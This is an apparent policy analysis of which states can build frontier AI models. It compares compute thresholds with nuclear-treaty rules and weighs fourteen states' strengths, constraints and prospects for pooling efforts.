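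A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses a fifth as much compute as Grok 4's. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which has 24,000 AI chips, could complete one in under five months if its scientific users gave it up. Judged only by hardware for the final run, Germany could already train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models. It lacks Anthropic's methods and data, and the much larger amount of compute that went into finding them. For such a state, getting chips for experiments and people who know how to use them may now be a bigger obstacle than the final run.

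Falling compute requirements weaken a treaty that relies on counting FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold would cover more models each year while missing some of the most capable ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering any threshold meant to catch models with a dangerous ability. Eventually developers could train such models on clusters too small to monitor.

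How soon that would happen depends almost entirely on the disputed rate. Suppose an ability needs 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027. If the requirement falls 2.8-fold a year, it will be about 1.3×10^25 FLOP two years later, slightly more than the first Mistral Large used. If it falls tenfold a year, it will be 10^24 FLOP by then, half of what SK Telecom used for A.X K1 with about 1,500 chips.

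## Which states stand on each side in late 2026

A fixed compute threshold for deciding which states are capable of frontier AI goes out of date within a couple of years. An assessor can instead use what a state's developers have already built, how long the state would need to build a frontier model, or a list of named states. Nuclear agreements have used versions of all these rules, and some are old enough to show how each rule has worked over time. Between one and thirteen of the fourteen states compared below count as capable, depending on the rule.

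### Four ways to draw the line

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty classifies states by what they had already done. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. The cutoff had passed by the time the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no other state could still qualify by testing a device.

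This kind of rule is easy to check, since nuclear explosions are hard to hide, and it favors the states that tested first. But it doesn't count anything that happens after the cut-off. India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, but none of them can be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Changing the date would require approval from a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

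A cut-off date would become outdated much faster in AI. Suppose a treaty had defined a frontier state as one whose developers had matched GPT-3's training compute by the end of August 2021. Israel would have qualified because AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1 that month. On published figures, China would have narrowly missed the cut-off, because Inspur didn't launch Yuan 1.0, which used comparable training compute, until late September. Five years later, China has several strong developers and Israel has none near the frontier.

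The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies partly on a threshold for an input, the possession of a nuclear reactor. The treaty takes effect only when a particular group of states has ratified it, and Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains how negotiators chose the group. Several governments insisted on including the five nuclear-weapon states and three "threshold states" (India, Israel and Pakistan). Others would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or that contained only those eight. The negotiators therefore wrote a formula with three conditions:

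- The state belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996.
- It formally took part in the conference's 1996 session.
- It appeared in one of two IAEA lists of countries with power reactors or research reactors.

Just one day before the membership date, the conference had decided to admit Israel and other new members. The participation requirement excluded Yugoslavia, whose seat was in dispute. The formula covered 44 states, including all eight that the negotiators needed. It also included Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire, which had small research reactors but were not close to building a bomb.

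An input threshold counts the equipment in a state, regardless of who uses it or why. A threshold based on chips in a state's territory could count Malaysia as capable of frontier AI development because of data centres that foreign companies equip and run. The threshold would also have to be raised every year.

A relative threshold has no number to update. The IAEA's Statute, as printed in the East German law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), reserved board seats for the nine members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". But somebody has to judge who is most advanced. Mayhew (2026) recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* that when states were drafting the Statute, Egypt wanted any country claiming superiority in atomic energy to prove it. Belgium, then a leading supplier of raw nuclear material, argued that producers deserved seats by right.

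The outgoing board makes the decision under the Statute, so sitting members choose who stays. In 1984, states amended the Statute to add a tenth seat so that they could make room for China without removing anyone. The amendment took effect only in 1990. A group of the "most advanced" AI states would probably also find it easier to add members than to drop one that had fallen behind.

Under a time rule, the assessor estimates how long a state would need to build frontier AI after deciding to do so. This is the only one of the four rules that measures latent capability directly, and it ranks states higher if they have prepared. American negotiators used it in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which they designed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. Their estimate depended on inspectors knowing how many centrifuges Iran had and how well they worked. An AI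 assessor would need similar detail about chips, engineers and power connections, and would also have to specify which frontier the state must reach. Someone would have to keep repeating the estimate to keep it current.

Naming states in the text of an agreement avoids measurement but rewards bargaining, since governments negotiate over which states to name. Annex 2 of the test-ban treaty sets out a formula and then lists the 44 states. That list no longer matches the states that have reactors, since the United Arab Emirates now has four large power reactors but isn't on it.

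The list has also kept the treaty from taking effect. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* counts 35 ratifications among the 44 listed states. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. A working paper for the CTBT Article XIV Conference (2025) found no tangible progress since 2023 among the nuclear-weapon states that have yet to ratify, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) lists the treaty as still not in force. The parties can't shorten the list through the treaty's own amendment procedure, because Article VII, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), lets states propose amendments only after the treaty enters into force.

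### Fourteen states compared

The next table gives each state's strongest input and its binding constraint, which is the input most likely to stop the state from supporting a frontier developer within two years. The table assumes that the United States keeps allowing chip sales wherever it allows them now. If it stopped, chips would become the binding constraint for every other state.

| State | Strongest input | Binding constraint |
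|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips. It has received about 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022. | Electricity. Grid queues are long, though many developers avoid them by burning gas on site. |
| China | Laboratories. Several developers are about half a year behind the frontier. | Chips. It has received about 10% of recent compute, and its own chips are years behind Nvidia's. |
| United Kingdom | Researchers, including Google DeepMind's staff in London. | Electricity. A new data centre takes about 34 months to start operating. |
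| France | A laboratory, Mistral, that trains large models from scratch. | Money. Mistral earns less than $1 billion a year. |
| Germany | Money. It has Europe's largest economy. | Electricity. A new data centre takes about 42 months. |
| South Korea | Laboratories. Its developers train large models from scratch. | Electricity. A new data centre takes about 40 months. |
| Japan | Money, from both government and industry. | Laboratories. None has published a training run near frontier scale. |
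| Canada | Researchers. | Money. A frontier programme would cost about 5% of GDP a year. |
| India | Researchers. It has about 50,000 AI authors and inventors. | Chips. It depends on foreign suppliers and foreign capital. |
| Israel | Researchers, some with experience of training large models. | Money. A frontier programme would cost about a fifth of GDP a year. |
| United Arab Emirates | Electricity. A new data centre takes about 22 months. | Engineers who have run a very large training job. |
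| Saudi Arabia | Money, along with plentiful energy. | Engineers who have run a very large training job. |
| Singapore | Researchers. It has one of the highest numbers per inhabitant. | Electricity. A site like Colossus 2 would use up to a fifth of national output. |
| Russia | Electricity. It is the world's fourth-largest producer. | Chips. US export controls come close to a total ban. |

Several of these judgements are close. Britain, for example, is short of computing capacity as well as grid connections. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of its public programme, draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The government has committed £2 billion to a twentyfold expansion of public computing by 2030. A group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to train an open-weight national model, due in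 late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski note that official documents don't claim this will put Britain at the frontier.

Japan's shortage of computing power may soon ease. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. If each Rubin is at least as fast as a B300, the cluster will equal at least 69,000 H100s and could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight months. But it would match the computing power SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025 only if each Rubin equaled 22 H100s. Noetra is building models for robots and factories, so even a successful run might not produce a general-purpose frontier model.

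South Korea does well by number of models. Its science ministry counts eight Korean entries for 2025 on Epoch AI's list of notable models and four more from the first half of 2026. The United States had 59 entries for 2025 and China had 35. But Brookings finds that Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

The Gulf states have money and energy, but much of their planned computing capacity has not been built. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN is aiming for 2,200 megawatts of data centres, more than Colossus 2 needs today. Neither country has shown that it can operate a training cluster of that size. They may be able to hire engineers more easily than most states can, so this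 constraint could ease faster than Germany's.

Germany's AI companies are mostly specialists, such as DeepL in translation and Black Forest Labs in image models. Aleph Alpha, which tried to build general-purpose language models, agreed in April 2026 to combine with Canada's Cohere (Fortune, 2026). If the combined company trains a strong model, both countries will have some claim to it.

France and Germany could both benefit from the EU's planned gigafactories. In July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. Few are likely to be running within two years.

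The entry for Russia is the least certain, because little reliable public information exists about its AI clusters. Yandex trained a 100-billion-parameter model in 2022, so the country has had people with the right experience. Russia could try to buy chips from China, but Chinese developers don't have enough for themselves.

### What the competing readings disagree about

On the narrowest reading, only the United States is at the frontier. Winter-Levy writes that American companies make the most powerful models, and Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Most estimates put China three to eight months behind in 2026.

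Woodward and Rogoyski instead divide the world into two producers, the United States and China, and everyone else. They conclude that no third state is "credibly on a path to independent frontier capability".

These two readings differ mainly in their definition of "frontier". Woodward and Rogoyski report Kimi K3's poor results at hacking, so they don't think China has caught up. They call China a producer because its companies make strong models that Beijing can control. Only the United States qualifies if "frontier" means the best model available, but China does too if it means close to the best. The answer also depends on the task, since Kimi K3 did much better at coding than at hacking.

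There is also a factual dispute over how long the lag is and whether it will grow. The US limits on remote access to chips and American companies' efforts to stop distillation both began in autumn 2026. The models that Chinese developers train over the next year will show how much those developers had relied on remote chips and on distillation.

The table supports Woodward and Rogoyski's view of third states. The 90 per cent figure they use for the two producers' share of AI computing power is somewhat too high, but correcting it would not change their conclusion. France and the Emirates come closest to being exceptions. France has a capable laboratory but not the money to expand it to frontier size, while the Emirates has money and power but lacks an experienced team.

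### Whether a group could get there together

Abecassis and colleagues make the strongest claim for pooling. They define frontier states as those that can "independently develop, deploy, and continuously advance" models at or near the state of the art. They argue that no single middle power meets that definition, but that a partnership of middle powers could feasibly produce frontier models.

In October 2025, the clusters counted in the proposal had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. The counts leave out most of the world's chips, so they are more useful for comparison than as totals. If the six could link all 79,000, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about seven months. One the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take more than a year, with no chips left for experiments or users. Even a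 completed run would not meet the definition, which requires continuous progress. The proposal therefore depends on chips that the partners have yet to buy.

Leicht accepts this and budgets for three million more chips. Leicht expects the project to produce a rough first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of its first clusters starting up. With luck, the project might release a frontier model within about two years of launching.

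That schedule looks optimistic. Even a modest data centre in France or Germany would take two years or more to start operating, so most of the early work would have to run on rented chips and requisitioned supercomputers while frontier AI continued to advance.

In theory, though, pooling resources would fix several of the shortages in the table. A group with Mistral's engineers, Canadian researchers, German money and French power stations would have no gap as serious as those its members have separately. Leicht would also welcome Britain for its researchers and capable government, and Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain. Australia and Norway could host data centres. But the members would still depend on American chips, and nobody knows whether threatening to withhold lithography machines would keep the United States supplying them.

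Leicht also doubts that the group would form, and ends the essay by predicting that no cabinet will approve the money. In an earlier essay, Leicht advised middle powers to stay out of a race they couldn't win. The two positions are compatible, because Leicht thinks that a determined coalition could reach the frontier, that it would be worth the cost only if American models became unavailable, and that governments lack the will to try.

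Other supporters of pooling have lower ambitions than Abecassis and colleagues. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to combine their money and technology, but it states that no middle power can match either leader across the whole range of AI technology. It wants the group to aim for bargaining power and for industrial uses such as robotics. Even that would cost several hundred billion dollars, by its estimate, while existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Silicon Continent proposes a shared model one or two steps behind the frontier. Chatham House, a British think tank, rules out frontier leadership for the EU even if its members pool their efforts.

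Most of this disagreement is about facts, in particular whether the United States would keep selling chips, whether the members would stay together, and how quickly a new company could learn. Counting what each country has today can't settle these questions. Some of the disagreement is about priorities. Ward-Jackson and McBride reject a fully European set of digital technologies as unaffordable at an estimated $300 billion over ten years, while Leicht considers $500 billion over four years manageable for a large enough coalition.

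Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for building models even when success is unlikely. It compares countries without frontier AI to sailing ships facing steam-powered ones. That disadvantage may be a good reason to want a frontier model, but it isn't evidence that a country could build one.

### Good enough in a crisis

The broadest definition includes any state that could quickly produce a usable model if it lost access to foreign ones. Ward-Jackson and McBride would require each participating country to have a national open-source laboratory, a strong AI company or something equivalent. They suggest Mistral for France and, for Britain, an expanded version of the government's Incubator for AI, its AI Security Institute, or both.

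This doesn't contradict the view that only two states produce frontier models, because the two readings describe different levels of ability. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves write that "a determined state can always build last year's model".

The main disagreement is over how useful last year's model would be. Woodward and Rogoyski think it would handle much routine cyber defence, such as sorting through activity logs and reviewing code, but would leave a state exposed to attackers with better models. Leicht thinks a second-best model is of little use in the situations that would justify building one. Abecassis and colleagues add that governments may block the release of strong open-weight models on security grounds, which would leave states that rely on adapting them with less to work from.

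Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a state with a good-enough model loses little by being behind. If it is large and growing, the widest reading includes many states that could build a model but would still be at a serious disadvantage. The premium differs between tasks and could grow or shrink, so nobody yet knows how much good-enough capability will be worth in a few years.

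### The count under three tests

The count below uses a strict and a middle test, both based on achievement, and a loose test based on time. The loose test uses South Korea's A.X K1 as its standard for "good enough" because Ward-Jackson and McBride don't set one. It credits Google DeepMind's models to the United States.

| Test | What a state needs | States that pass | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A developer whose best model matches the best anywhere | United States | 1 |
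| Middle | A developer whose best model, trained from scratch, is no more than nine months behind | United States, China | 2 |
| Loose | The ability to train a model the size of A.X K1 from scratch within a year | All fourteen except Singapore | 13 |

The loose test requires little hardware, so passing it depends on whether a state has a team that can use the chips. A.X K1's training took about two million chip-hours. If the final run accounts for 10 to 23 per cent of a project's computing, the same as its share of spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the whole project would need roughly 1,000 to 2,400 H200s for a year. Mistral has used 3,000 H200s for one model, Abu Dhabi's government cloud has more than 4,000 Blackwell chips and Germany's JUPITER has 24,000 AI chips.

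Developers in the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have already trained models with at least as much compute as A.X K1. The Saudi example is a 2024 model from the oil company Aramco.

The other seven states probably pass. Canada, Israel and Russia each have a developer that has trained a model with at least 100 billion parameters. Britain has the group working on Isambard-AI and can recruit from DeepMind's current and former staff. The case for Germany, Japan and India depends more on their researchers and computers than on any large model they have finished, so a stricter assessor might leave them out and count ten states.

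Singapore fails because its best-known programme, SEA-LION, builds on foreign models such as Llama and Qwen. Yet Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend SEA-LION as an example for Europe to copy. If adapting an open-weight model is enough, as it may be for many government uses, Singapore becomes the fourteenth state to pass, and many others would pass too.

Britain's position depends most on the definition. If DeepMind's work counts as British, Britain passed the strict test in late 2025, ahead of China, when Gemini 3 Pro outscored GPT-5.2. If it counts as American, Britain passes only the loose test, and it has no large model of its own as evidence.

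China passes the middle test fairly comfortably for now. But DeepSeek's researchers expect their lag to reach nine months if they can no longer distil American models, which would put China right at the limit. France might also pass if the limit were extended to a year, because Mistral was about ten months behind in May 2025, though it has probably fallen further behind since.

An input threshold would give yet another list. If a state needed 615,000 H100-equivalents on its territory, the number SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, the United States and China would pass easily. Countries outside the United States, China and Europe had perhaps 2.6 million in total, so one or two that host large American data centres might also pass, despite having no frontier developer.

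A state can pass all three tests in the table with imported chips. No state would pass a test that required it to build frontier models entirely without foreign suppliers, since even the United States and China depend on other countries for chips.
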